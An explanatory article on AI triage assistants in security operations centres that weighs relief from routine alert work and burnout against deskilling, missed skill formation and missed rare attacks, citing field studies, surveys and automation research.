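# AI assistants for security analysts: relief from routine work and the risk of deskilling

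## What security analysts do and where AI assistants fit in

AI assistants for security analysts are systems built on language models that help analysts investigate signs of a cyberattack. The analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations run their own SOC, and others pay a provider that watches many customers. Most SOCs are small, usually with two to ten staff, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026).

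Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, divides the work of every security operations centre (SOC) into five jobs: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the resulting alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real attacks. Language models can help with all five. The debate over relief from routine work and loss of skill is mostly about triage, which is repetitive and is where beginners start.

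### Alerts, tickets and tiers

An alert is an automatic notice that some activity matched a detection rule. A rule may match a certain string of characters in network traffic or a connection to a domain that attackers have used before. Alerts are based on logs, the records that firewalls, servers and laptops keep of what happens on them. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers these logs in one place and lets analysts search them. Triage means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or must be escalated to a more senior colleague. The analyst's conclusion, called the verdict, is benign, uncertain or malicious. The analyst documents and closes each alert in a ticket, which is the case record.

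Most SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes a scheme in which Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, do the first triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attackers that detection rules have missed. Tier 1 work can also train new analysts. At one university SOC, students fill the Tier 1 posts, and managers review their reports and mentor them.

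A false positive is a harmless event that a tool flags as an attack, and a false negative is an attack it misses. Analysts complain mostly about false positives. The best-known figure is one analyst's estimate, given in an interview for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022): "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In a small survey by the same researchers, one respondent reported one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 real threats in 200 alerts.

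Many of these alerts are what Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees called benign triggers, where the rule worked as written but the activity had a legitimate reason. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. To dismiss that alarm, an analyst has to know what the customer sells.

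The fullest count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, which analysed 115 million network alerts raised at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's SOC had nine members and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, at least 27% to failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. The centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so it probably attracts more hostile traffic than a company behind a strict firewall, and from 2020 a blocking system handled some of the alerts automatically. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not have been detected from the network alerts, so faster triage of those alerts would not have caught them.

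Proportions like these make triage hard for both people and machines. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, point to the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Suppose 100,000 alerts arrive in a day and 10 of them belong to real attacks, the proportion at the supercomputing centre. A reviewer who is right 99% of the time on both kinds will flag about 10 real alerts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged alert in a hundred is real. Closing every alert as benign would be right 99.99% of the time but miss every attack. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for an analyst or an AI system doing the same job.

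### One alert, by hand

The steps below come from the work of two doctoral students who spent fourteen months as Tier 1 analysts in a university SOC. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) reproduces the record of one alert from November 2025. A machine on the university network had contacted an outside address over an encrypted connection. The traffic matched a rule for a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access, and for the command-and-control server the attacker would use to direct it. The team's AI agent ran the lookups in that record, but an analyst working by hand checks the same systems.

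The analyst first checks the outside address by copying the domain and numerical address from the ticket into VirusTotal, a website that collects results from many security products. For this alert, 17 of 95 products flagged the domain and none flagged the numerical address.

Next, the analyst has to identify the internal machine, because the alert gives only the university's public address, which many machines can share. The analyst searches the SIEM for connections to the suspicious address around the time of the alert and finds the internal address they came from.

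That address still does not identify a device, because the network assigns addresses temporarily. The analyst pastes the address and the time into a tool that looks up which device held the address then, and gets back a device name and a hardware identifier. They paste those into a device directory to find the registered owner.

The analyst then judges whether the activity is an intrusion or something ordinary that happened to match a rule. Finally, the analyst writes the report, attaches screenshots from each system as evidence, and closes or escalates the ticket.

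The researchers timed themselves on eight real tickets, working each one both by hand and with their agent. On the four tickets they worked by hand first, manual triage took 13 to 18 minutes, about 16 on average. On the other four it took 9 to 11 minutes, but they already knew the case from the run with the agent. They did not time the steps within each ticket, so the best evidence of how the work divides between copying and judgement is their own description in a later paper. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) says that much of a shift goes on copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting, and that deciding whether the alert is a real intrusion takes a small fraction of the elapsed time. Each system has its own login, query language and output format, and none of them passes its results to the next.

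The two kinds of work overlap, because the copying can involve judgement. Some analysts at the university identified the machine first and skipped the remaining lookups once they had an innocent explanation for the traffic, such as a routine software update.

Judging an alert may take little time, but it requires knowledge that analysts can't look up. The university SOC received many alerts about a service that lets outsiders reach a computer behind a firewall. Both attackers and students running their own projects use that service. Analysts who knew the campus closed most of these alerts as benign.

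Moosmann and colleagues tested this step by showing 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from that SOC's own alarms and asking for a verdict and a reason. The verdict was right 83% of the time, but only 39% of the explanations matched the actual cause. One case was the organisation's own scheduled security scan, which is trivial to explain if the analyst recognises the scanning server and puzzling otherwise. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. Twelve people in one SOC are too few to represent the profession, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a record of correctly closed tickets is weak evidence of understanding.

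### How a triage agent does the same job

A triage agent is an AI assistant that investigates an alert step by step and drafts or issues a verdict. The university team's agent uses a common design called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use. The language model receives the ticket and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that lay out the SOC's procedure. It generates a short piece of reasoning about what information is missing, then a request for a tool, such as a VirusTotal lookup for a domain. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model generates its next request based on that result, and the loop continues until there is enough material for a report.

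For the November alert, the agent pulled the network logs, checked the domain and the address, searched the SIEM for the internal machine, traced it to a device and looked up the owner. It concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. It included the evidence from each lookup in its report, where an analyst could check it.

The version that the SOC's analysts later used let the model call only a fixed list of read-only functions. The model could search logs but not disable an account or close a ticket, so a failed run wasted an investigation without changing any system. The interface also showed every query and raw result, so an analyst could trace a claim in the report back to its source.

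A draft can still be wrong. Another alert at the university warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent's first report called it malicious, based on the matched rule and the outside address's poor reputation, and recommended isolating the server. The agent corrected its report only because the researcher on the case doubted it and knew to have the agent check the traffic itself. The request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

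### Three arrangements

SOCs can divide triage between analyst and AI in several ways. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. Three arrangements cover most of what people now build and study.

With the simplest kind of assistant, a chatbot, the analyst runs the investigation and asks for help with parts of it. One interviewee in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) gave a language model a device's documentation, then a log file from the device, and asked the model to process the file. Others use chatbots to word their reports. A chatbot without access to the SOC's systems works only with what the analyst pastes in, so the analyst still does most of the copying.

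The university's system is an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report with a proposed verdict, which the analyst checks, edits and files under their own name. The distinction between such an agent and a chatbot is not always clear. Under the system prompt printed with the team's first paper, the model writes the SIEM query and then waits for a person to run it.

The third arrangement is an agent that closes alerts itself. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small prototype that labels each alert "escalate" or "close" and gives a reason. In a trial on six invented alerts, it closed one about unusual web traffic from an automated software build system after finding no sign of malice. If such an agent mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack, nobody will notice unless the SOC rechecks closed tickets.

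| Step | Chatbot on request | Agent that drafts | Agent that closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the outside address | Analyst | Agent | Agent |
| Find the internal machine in the SIEM | Analyst, perhaps with help on the query | Agent | Agent |
| Trace the machine to its owner | Analyst | Agent | Agent |
| Reach a verdict | Analyst, perhaps after asking for an explanation | Agent proposes, analyst decides | Agent; analysts see only what it escalates |
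| Write up | Analyst, with help on wording | Agent drafts, analyst edits and files | Agent |

Each move to the right in the table removes more tedium, and also more of the occasions on which an analyst practises.

### How many SOCs use AI

AI use is already common in security operations centers (SOCs), and much of it is informal. SANS (2026) surveyed 444 people who work in security operations and reported that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, while 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The full report, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), states that the other 43% use the tools without making them part of the workflow. The remaining respondents said their SOC prohibits such tools or that they did not know. *How to Implement an AI Security Operations Center* (Crowley) reports that informal use was 40% a year earlier.

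These figures overstate the spread of AI assistants in the sense used here. The category "AI or machine-learning tools" includes older statistical software that sorts alerts without a language model, and the headline numbers do not separate chatbots from triage agents. Informal use still matters because when analysts use AI on their own initiative, their managers may not know which verdicts it influenced or whether anyone checked them.

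### Relief and skill

Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of ineffectiveness that come from prolonged stress at work. People hope AI assistants will reduce it by taking over the copying and the many harmless alerts.

AI assistants raise two concerns about skill. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use, and it threatens experienced analysts who stop reading raw traffic. Missed skill formation is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. A SOC that watches only for declining skill will not notice missed skill formation, because newcomers never had the skill in the first place.

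Over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting AI output with less checking than its error rate warrants. Even a skilled analyst can do this when in a hurry. It becomes harder to avoid as skill fades, and Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

We therefore need evidence on whether handing over routine work relieves analysts and whether it weakens their skills. Time saved per ticket is not enough to show relief, because a manager can fill that time with more tickets. To measure skill loss directly, researchers can test analysts with the AI switched off and compare their performance with their own earlier results or with those of similar analysts who never had the assistant.

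## Why taking over routine triage might reduce burnout

The argument that AI assistants can reduce burnout has three premises: routine triage is a main cause of burnout among analysts, AI can take over that triage, and analysts will spend the freed time on work they find worthwhile. Microsoft, which sells security software, made much the same argument in a blog post during the COVID-19 pandemic, before analysts had today's AI assistants. It described automating repetitive tasks so that people could concentrate on complex threats and hunt for attackers who had got past the first line of defence. The post's explanation of burnout came from 2015 fieldwork that researchers still build on.

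### How dull work turns into burnout

SOCs rarely let outsiders watch them work. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes how a research team got around this restriction after years of interviews and short visits. An anthropologist trained five students with computer science backgrounds in participant observation, in which the researcher does the job under study, and the students then took jobs in SOCs. The fieldwork lasted four years and covered two academic and three corporate SOCs. *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity* (Ou, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) lists the students' roles as Tier 1 and Tier 2 analyst, incident responder and software developer.

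The researchers had expected urgent investigations but found the work boring. Their first fieldworker burned out within a few weeks. He handled malware alerts, which required close attention but no creativity. He searched 70 gigabytes of logs a day to work out when and where each event had happened. Each event took him about 10 minutes, and he processed at least 15 a day.

In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015) based their explanation of burnout on six months in one corporate SOC and checked it against field notes from a university SOC. Human capital is economists' term for what a society or firm gains by educating and training people. The model has four factors. Skills let analysts deal with alerts confidently, and analysts need regular training because attacks change. Empowerment is the authority and access that managers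 grant, such as privileged access to user accounts. Creativity is the ability to handle a situation that is new to the analyst. Growth is the knowledge an analyst gains from handling varied incidents, which brings a sense of accomplishment.

Each factor strengthens the next. Managers trust skilled analysts with more access and more freedom to depart from the written procedure. Analysts can then try something new when an incident doesn't fit the procedure, and what they learn from doing so adds to their skills.

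The same loop can also make an analyst's situation worse. The 2017 article opens with "Adam", a composite of several analysts. When he was new, he tried to investigate alerts properly, but whenever he needed to check something he was told "no access". He now escalates anything difficult, closes anything easy and counts his closed events. He learns nothing that would persuade a manager to trust him with more. According to Sundaramurthy and colleagues, burnout sets in when analysts are stuck in this cycle, feel they accomplish nothing and tire of the repetition.

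Management, metrics and automation affect the loop from outside. A SOC has to protect its organisation and justify its budget, and managers justify the budget with numbers such as tickets closed per day. Because those numbers affect the budget immediately, managers tend to concentrate on them and neglect the four factors. Automation helps these factors by removing repetitive tasks, but in the SOCs that the students joined, it worked only where analysts regularly reviewed their own procedures to find bottlenecks, which the researchers call reflection.

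In this model, repetition is harmful in large part because it keeps analysts from learning. An AI assistant that does Adam's lookups but leaves him with no access and the same daily count would remove some tedium without breaking the cycle. Because the model comes from field notes, it is good evidence of how burnout can develop in a SOC, but it doesn't reliably show how much each factor contributes.

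### Workload, control and the right level of difficulty

Two older psychological theories help place routine triage among the other possible causes of burnout. *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies both to SOCs.

Michael Leiter and Christina Maslach identified six areas of working life in which a bad fit between person and job contributes to burnout: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Control means having enough authority to do the job. Reward includes recognition as well as pay, community means relations with colleagues, and values means whether the job matches what the person thinks is important. An AI assistant that takes over routine triage directly affects workload. Any effect on the other five areas depends on what the SOC changes at the same time.

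The other is flow theory, from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. Flow is the state of being fully absorbed in a task, and it occurs when the challenge slightly exceeds the person's skill. People become anxious when the challenge is far above their skill and bored when it is far below. An experienced analyst who dismisses the same software-update alert every morning is bored. A newcomer who has to work out alone whether a server is compromised is likely to be anxious. Thimmaraju and colleagues consider both boredom and anxiety very likely among people who analyse SIEM alerts, and argue that either can lead to burnout if it persists.

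When an AI assistant removes the easy alerts, the remaining ones are harder on average. That should help experienced analysts but could overwhelm newcomers. Nobody has yet shown these effects in a SOC. Thimmaraju and colleagues drew their data from 106 job advertisements, and they present the link between skill mismatch and burnout as a hypothesis to test.

### Is routine triage a main cause?

Interviews with analysts partly support the first premise. Alahmadi and colleagues found that checking alarms was tedious and concluded that it can wear analysts out and eventually desensitise them. In their survey of 20 practitioners, 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, while four disagreed. The analyst who put false positives at 99% said, "but we still have to look at them". Analysts at outside providers feel pressure to pass on anything suspicious,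 because a missed attack could bring a fine or make them look incompetent.

Some of this tedium starts outside the SOC. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team couldn't explain either. The traffic came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC. A triage agent might have closed those alerts faster, but a message from whoever installed the tool would have prevented the investigation.

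By contrast, 15 of the 18 people interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) said that false positives were not a major issue. The interviewees were eight analysts and ten managers. Their most common complaint was low visibility, meaning that the SOC did not know which devices were on the network or how they connected. About 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised it.

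The two sets of interviews conflict less than they appear to. Many of the alarms that tired Alahmadi's interviewees were benign triggers, which a person asked about false positives may leave out. Kokulu and colleagues were also asking what hampers a SOC, and an alarm that barely hampers the SOC can still tire the analyst who closes it repeatedly. When the interviewer invited other complaints, one manager named burnout and another said that analysts constantly need something new because their tasks and tools are repetitive. Still, the interviews don't support the idea that false alarms are the main problem with SOC work.

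Evidence from people who already do the harder work weakens the premise further. *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders* (Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) combined questionnaires with records of digital activity from 35 people who respond to attacks. More than half of them, 19, were burned out, so working outside the alert queue clearly did not protect them. Burnout was associated with heavier workload, limited control, poor teamwork and too little recognition. The burned-out responders often worked more than 40 hours a week, slept badly and had more email, meetings and after-hours collaboration. The sample is small, and the study can't separate causes from effects, since an exhausted person may also need longer to finish the same work.

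The components of burnout may also respond differently to relief from routine work. *Cyber Exodus* (Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label symptoms of burnout in 354,861 posts from five online communities of security and IT staff, and found at least one symptom in 12,237 of them. Exhaustion was associated with nearly every kind of complaint about understaffing or overwork. Mental distance, in which people stop believing that their job is worth doing, was associated with disillusionment about technology and mismatched values, but not with operational problems. Among posts with a single symptom, those expressing mental distance mentioned an intention to leave about twice as often as those expressing any other symptom.

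If that pattern holds for SOC analysts, an AI assistant could make them less tired without doing much for those closest to quitting. But three-quarters of the posts came from a forum for system administrators, and two trained coders often disagreed about which posts showed mental distance. The fieldwork also suggests that one symptom can lead to the other, since Adam lost interest after months of repetitive work that taught him nothing. Routine triage is therefore a credible cause of boredom and exhaustion, but the evidence does not show that it is the main cause of burnout.

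### Can a machine take it over?

The second premise had some support before language models. The students in the fieldwork helped analysts build a simple portal that collected logs in a database, matched them automatically and gave the analyst a completed ticket. The portal cut the malware lookup from 10 minutes to 10 seconds. For an analyst handling 15 events a day, this reduced search time from two and a half hours to two and a half minutes.

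The portal showed what happened, who was involved, when and where, but the analyst still had to work out how and why. Today's triage agents also draft a verdict, and later studies of working SOCs measure how much time the agents save. The premise is therefore safest for gathering evidence. For the rest of triage, it depends on the quality of the verdicts.

An agent can take over less triage when the SOC doesn't know which devices are on its network. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that the SOC had no full inventory of its organisation's devices. An interviewee at a university expected every student to bring at least four devices to class. An agent can search an incomplete inventory quickly, but it can't find a device's owner if nobody recorded one. The ticket then goes back to the analyst, who has to ask around.

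Managers are also keener on automation than analysts are. In the same interviews, 78% of managers and 33% of analysts said their SOC had too little of it. One analyst complained that managers cared more about automation than about the work itself and did not realise that quality was falling. Another was pleased with automation because a script now collected figures from 20 clients in a couple of minutes, a chore that required no judgement and used to take an hour.

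*Human Performance in Security Operations* (Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, 2025) cites a warning that beyond a certain point new technology makes operations more complex and people less effective. An assistant that needs its own login, its own tuning and frequent correction could use up part of the time it saves.

### Where the freed time goes

Analysts seem to prefer other work to triage. Cyentia Institute's *Voice of the Analyst Study* (2017) asked 160 SOC staff about 12 activities, including how much they enjoyed each and how much expertise it needed. They tended to enjoy the activities that demanded expertise. They rated threat hunting and forensics (the detailed examination of digital evidence) near the top for enjoyment, and monitoring and triage low. Monitoring and triage also took the most time, about a quarter of the working week on average among those who did it.

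A company that sells software to automate triage commissioned the study, although Cyentia says the company's only influence on the findings was helping to set the research goals. The study also suggests that routine work doesn't bother everyone. Some respondents liked tasks that others found boring, and Cyentia suggests that some people want to work their shift, go home and forget about it. Entry-level staff appeared more satisfied than experts, despite doing what many call grunt work. Several saw the job as better than their previous one and as a way into the profession.

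Managers decide whether analysts get to do the work they prefer. The SOC manager in the fieldwork first responded to a new labour-saving portal by giving more people alerts to process. Seeing how easy the portal was, he required the compliance analyst, who checked that the organisation followed its rules, to handle malware alerts as well. The task was outside the analyst's job description, and the portal was too technical for him. The researchers adapted the interface until every analyst could use it, and they report that the compliance analyst gained new skills.

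Suppose, using invented figures, that a shift lasts 480 minutes and each ticket takes 12, so an analyst closes 40 tickets. If an AI assistant cuts the time per ticket to 7 minutes, the same 40 tickets take 280 minutes, which leaves 200 minutes free. If the manager refills the queue, the analyst can close about 68 tickets instead (480 / 7 ≈ 68.6).

Suppose also that an analyst spends 3 minutes per ticket judging the evidence, with or without the assistant, and that the assistant saves time only on copying and searching.

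| Arrangement | Tickets judged | Minutes spent judging | Minutes left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| With AI, all freed time protected | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| With AI, about half the freed time protected | 54 | 162 | 102 |
| With AI, queue refilled | 68 | 204 | 4 |

With a full queue, the analyst works the same hours but makes 70% more judgements, so judging tickets takes up about 43% of the shift instead of 25%. The extra judgements replace copying between browser tabs, which analysts dislike, so some may prefer the new shift. But most of the extra tickets will be harmless, and each is another chance to dismiss a real attack.

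Managers can justify filling the freed time with more alerts on security grounds if those alerts would otherwise go unread. Many SOCs have more than enough alerts to do this, and the managers Kokulu and colleagues interviewed already counted tickets per analyst. A SOC that wants to relieve its analysts therefore has to reserve the time explicitly, for instance by scheduling hours for threat hunting and lowering the number of tickets it expects analysts to handle.

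### Harder cases and duller checking

Even if the time saved is protected, a triage agent that closes the easy alerts leaves the analyst with a steady run of ambiguous or serious ones for the rest of the shift. Easy alerts may be boring, but they let people recover between hard ones and give newcomers something they can finish. Incident response shows how demanding a run of serious cases can be. More than a third of the responders IBM (2022) surveyed worked over 12 hours a day during the most stressful period of an engagement.

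Those responders face emergencies, long hours and several incidents at once, whereas an analyst with harder tickets could still work ordinary shifts. The better comparison is with an analyst who has enough time for each case and a colleague to ask. Flow theory predicts that harder cases will engage people whose skills roughly match them and cause anxiety in people whose skills fall well short, so a SOC can't give everyone the same mix of tickets that the AI leaves. Reducing the number of tickets as they get harder would help, but it uses up some of the time the AI saved.

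If an agent only drafts verdicts, the analyst's work becomes monotonous in a different way. Instead of copying addresses between systems, the analyst reads report after report, most of them correct verdicts that nothing is wrong. Analysts did similar work before language models, because somebody had to check every automated alert. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that large numbers of unhelpful alarms lead to mistrust and a failure to respond. They cite the American retailer Target, whose new detection software spotted malware in 2013. The company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, and the attackers stole customers' credit card data. Kokulu and colleagues say the reason for the inaction is unknown, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

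A good report is less tiresome to check than a bare alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees wanted reliable alarms that came with an explanation of why they had fired and context about the organisation. Agents that gather evidence and show their queries can supply much of that. But checking dozens of clearer reports is still monotonous, and an analyst who almost always agrees with the agent has little reason to read closely. Letting the agent close alerts without review would remove the monotony, but no person would see the attacks it dismissed by mistake.

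### Causes that lie with management

Many of the field studies' findings have little to do with the alert queue. When Kokulu and colleagues asked about performance metrics, half of the analysts and a tenth of the managers considered them ineffective. One analyst said that counting events was a way to make the SOC seem to be improving. *SoK* (2026), a review of the factors that influence incident response, proposes a chain from metrics to burnout: metrics affect how well a SOC can show its value, too small a budget leads to poorly qualified analysts, and inadequate skills contribute to burnout. The review assembled the chain from separate findings, so the connections between them are a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the job demands-resources model, a standard theory in which burnout follows when demands exceed resources such as training, autonomy and support.

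Security leaders give similar explanations for their employees' burnout. In Gartner's *How Do Cybersecurity Leaders Address Employee Burnout?*, only 14% named alert fatigue among the main causes, well behind untrained middle managers and lack of recognition. Leaders seldom close alerts themselves and may underestimate how tiring the work is, but they have less reason to exaggerate management's failings.

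Maslach's six areas make it possible to compare these complaints with what an AI assistant could change.

| Area | Complaint in the field studies | Likely effect of taking over triage |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Long hours and repeated lookups | Direct relief, unless the queue refills |
| Control | No access to systems, rigid procedures | None unless managers grant more authority |
| Reward | Too little recognition | Small, though analysts may have more successes to show |
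| Community | Poor teamwork | None directly |
| Fairness | Metrics that analysts consider misleading | Worse if ticket targets rise with speed |
| Values | Producing numbers instead of protecting the organisation | Better if freed time goes to real investigation |

Supporters of automation can reply that an AI assistant can be worthwhile without addressing every cause of burnout. Removing two hours of copying helps an analyst even if the manager is still bad at giving praise. This argument is stronger under the model of Sundaramurthy and colleagues, in which the factors form a loop, so an improvement in one can spread to the others. An analyst freed from lookups can investigate something unfamiliar, which builds skill and gives the manager a reason to grant more access.

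That sequence needs a manager who notices the new skill and acts on it. During the debate over automation around 2020, Microsoft advised looking for lower-risk opportunities for Tier 1 analysts to think outside set procedures, and accepting that they would sometimes make mistakes. Its SOC also timed how quickly analysts picked up an alert only for types of alert that had proved to be real 90% of the time, so analysts gained nothing on that measure by rushing through less reliable types.

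## Why taking over routine triage might weaken skill

Routine triage bores analysts, but many of them learned the job by doing it. If an AI assistant takes it over, experienced analysts could lose skills and new analysts could fail to develop them. It could also weaken analysts' sense of what is normal on the network and make them worse at noticing the AI's rare mistakes. Much of this argument comes from a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft.

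### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to plant operators once a computer controls the process they used to control by hand. Bainbridge noted that designers may see people as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers can only automate what they know how to automate, so operators keep the rest. Operators then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

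An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running, but months of watching have left the operator less skilled. Watching is also hard, because the operator has to judge the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

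The argument fits a SOC imperfectly. A plant operator may have only minutes or seconds to stabilise a process, whereas an analyst can often spend longer on a suspicious alert. Bainbridge also made an exception for plants with frequent alarms, whose operators get plenty of practice from normal work. Analysts in a SOC with thousands of alerts a day get similar practice, at least until a triage agent starts closing those alerts.

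### Forgetting unused skills

People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that you passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimated that without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. On that average, an analyst who stopped writing SIEM queries in early January would lose half of their accuracy gain by mid-July.

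*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of 53 articles, found that people lost mental skills more readily than physical ones. Analysts' judgement may therefore fade sooner than a physical skill would. The meta-analysis covered skills that involve some physical movement, so it is only a rough guide to reading logs.

These figures apply to people who stop completely, whereas analysts with a triage agent still check its verdicts or investigate what it escalates. Their skills will therefore probably fade unevenly, and most in the steps that the agent performs on every alert. Analysts need those steps when the agent is down, or when they want to check its report against the raw logs.

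### Newcomers who never learn

Bainbridge thought that operators gain useful knowledge of a process only by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. Classroom teaching without that practice leaves people with facts they half understand and soon forget. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A SOC that adopts a triage agent today is in a similar position if its senior analysts learned by triaging the kinds of alerts the agent now handles.

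Dean De Beer, co-founder of the security company Command Zero, applies the same idea to analysts in Security Point Break's *Balancing AI Efficiency and Human Judgment in Cybersecurity*. He says analysts have to judge, observe the result and adjust over thousands of cases before they develop what looks like instinct. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that an industry that hands all its ticket triage and log analysis to AI eliminates the work that trains its future experts. It adds that the remaining staff could operate powerful agents but could not work out what had gone wrong when one failed.

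*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from six years of student security competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University. Students who returned to compete after AI tools became widespread improved at nearly half the rate of earlier returning students, even after the researchers adjusted for time spent on the platform. New entrants, however, arrived better prepared than in any previous year.

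Kearns and colleagues conclude that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. If students used AI during the competitions, their scores measure the student and the tool together. Students who start at a higher level also have less room to improve. Only a test without AI could show whether students learned less or had less left to learn.

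### Losing the sense of what is normal

Analysts recognise an attack partly by how it differs from everything else they see. For *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009) interviewed analysts, surveyed 54 analysts and used the findings to create a composite character, Marcus. He arrives at work to 38 alerts from the night before. He immediately discards several, including a web server attack on a machine that he knows has no web server and a Windows attack on a Linux machine. He gives his full attention to an alert about the company's email server because he knows that the server holds sensitive information and that the firewall leaves the targeted port open for travelling staff.

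An analyst who handles hundreds of harmless alerts may pick up this kind of knowledge without trying, for instance by learning which server runs the nightly backups. If a triage agent closes those alerts, the analyst no longer sees them. Bainbridge described something similar in control rooms, where operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who had to take over quickly without that feel could act only on minimal information.

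*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) offers indirect support. In its experiment, 51 people classified simulated alerts. Half of the alerts were false alarms for one group, and 96% were for the other. The 96% group worked more slowly but caught nearly all the attacks, while the other group caught about 90%. Roden had expected more false alarms to make people worse. He suggests, partly from his own experience, that a stream of harmless alerts reinforces what normal activity looks like and makes attacks stand out. But at a 96% false alarm rate, 50 alerts contain only two attacks, so the near-perfect score rests on few chances to miss one. A simulation also can't show what analysts learn about a real network over months.

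Analysts can also learn what is normal on a network by helping to run it. Marcus knows the email server because he helped configure it, and most of the people Goodall and colleagues interviewed were network or system administrators with security duties. An analyst who sees the network only through alerts risks losing more skill when an agent takes over triage than one who also helps run the network.

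### Missing rare mistakes

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a source of information on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Later experiments found that people who search one item after another miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the proportion of targets that people missed rose fourfold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from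 harmless items about as well as before, but they were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

The effect may be smaller in a SOC. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published average is probably too high. The shift was also stronger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, and analysts seldom learn that about an alert they have closed. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count doubtful items as targets. The experiments also used images, whereas an analyst may spend many minutes on one alert and consult several systems.

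*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) came closer to security work. Participants processed 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at catching the attacks that get through as automation filters out more of them. Roden's participants, by contrast, did better when attacks were rarer. One possible reason is that they only had to look for attacks, while the email participants also had clerical work to do.

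### A day with 1,000 alerts

In an invented example, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its triage agent correctly closes 95% of the harmless alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the attacks. The results are daily averages.

| | All alerts | Left for analysts | Closed by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 990 | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| Attacks | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 941 |
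| Share that are attacks | 1% | 16% | 0.05% |

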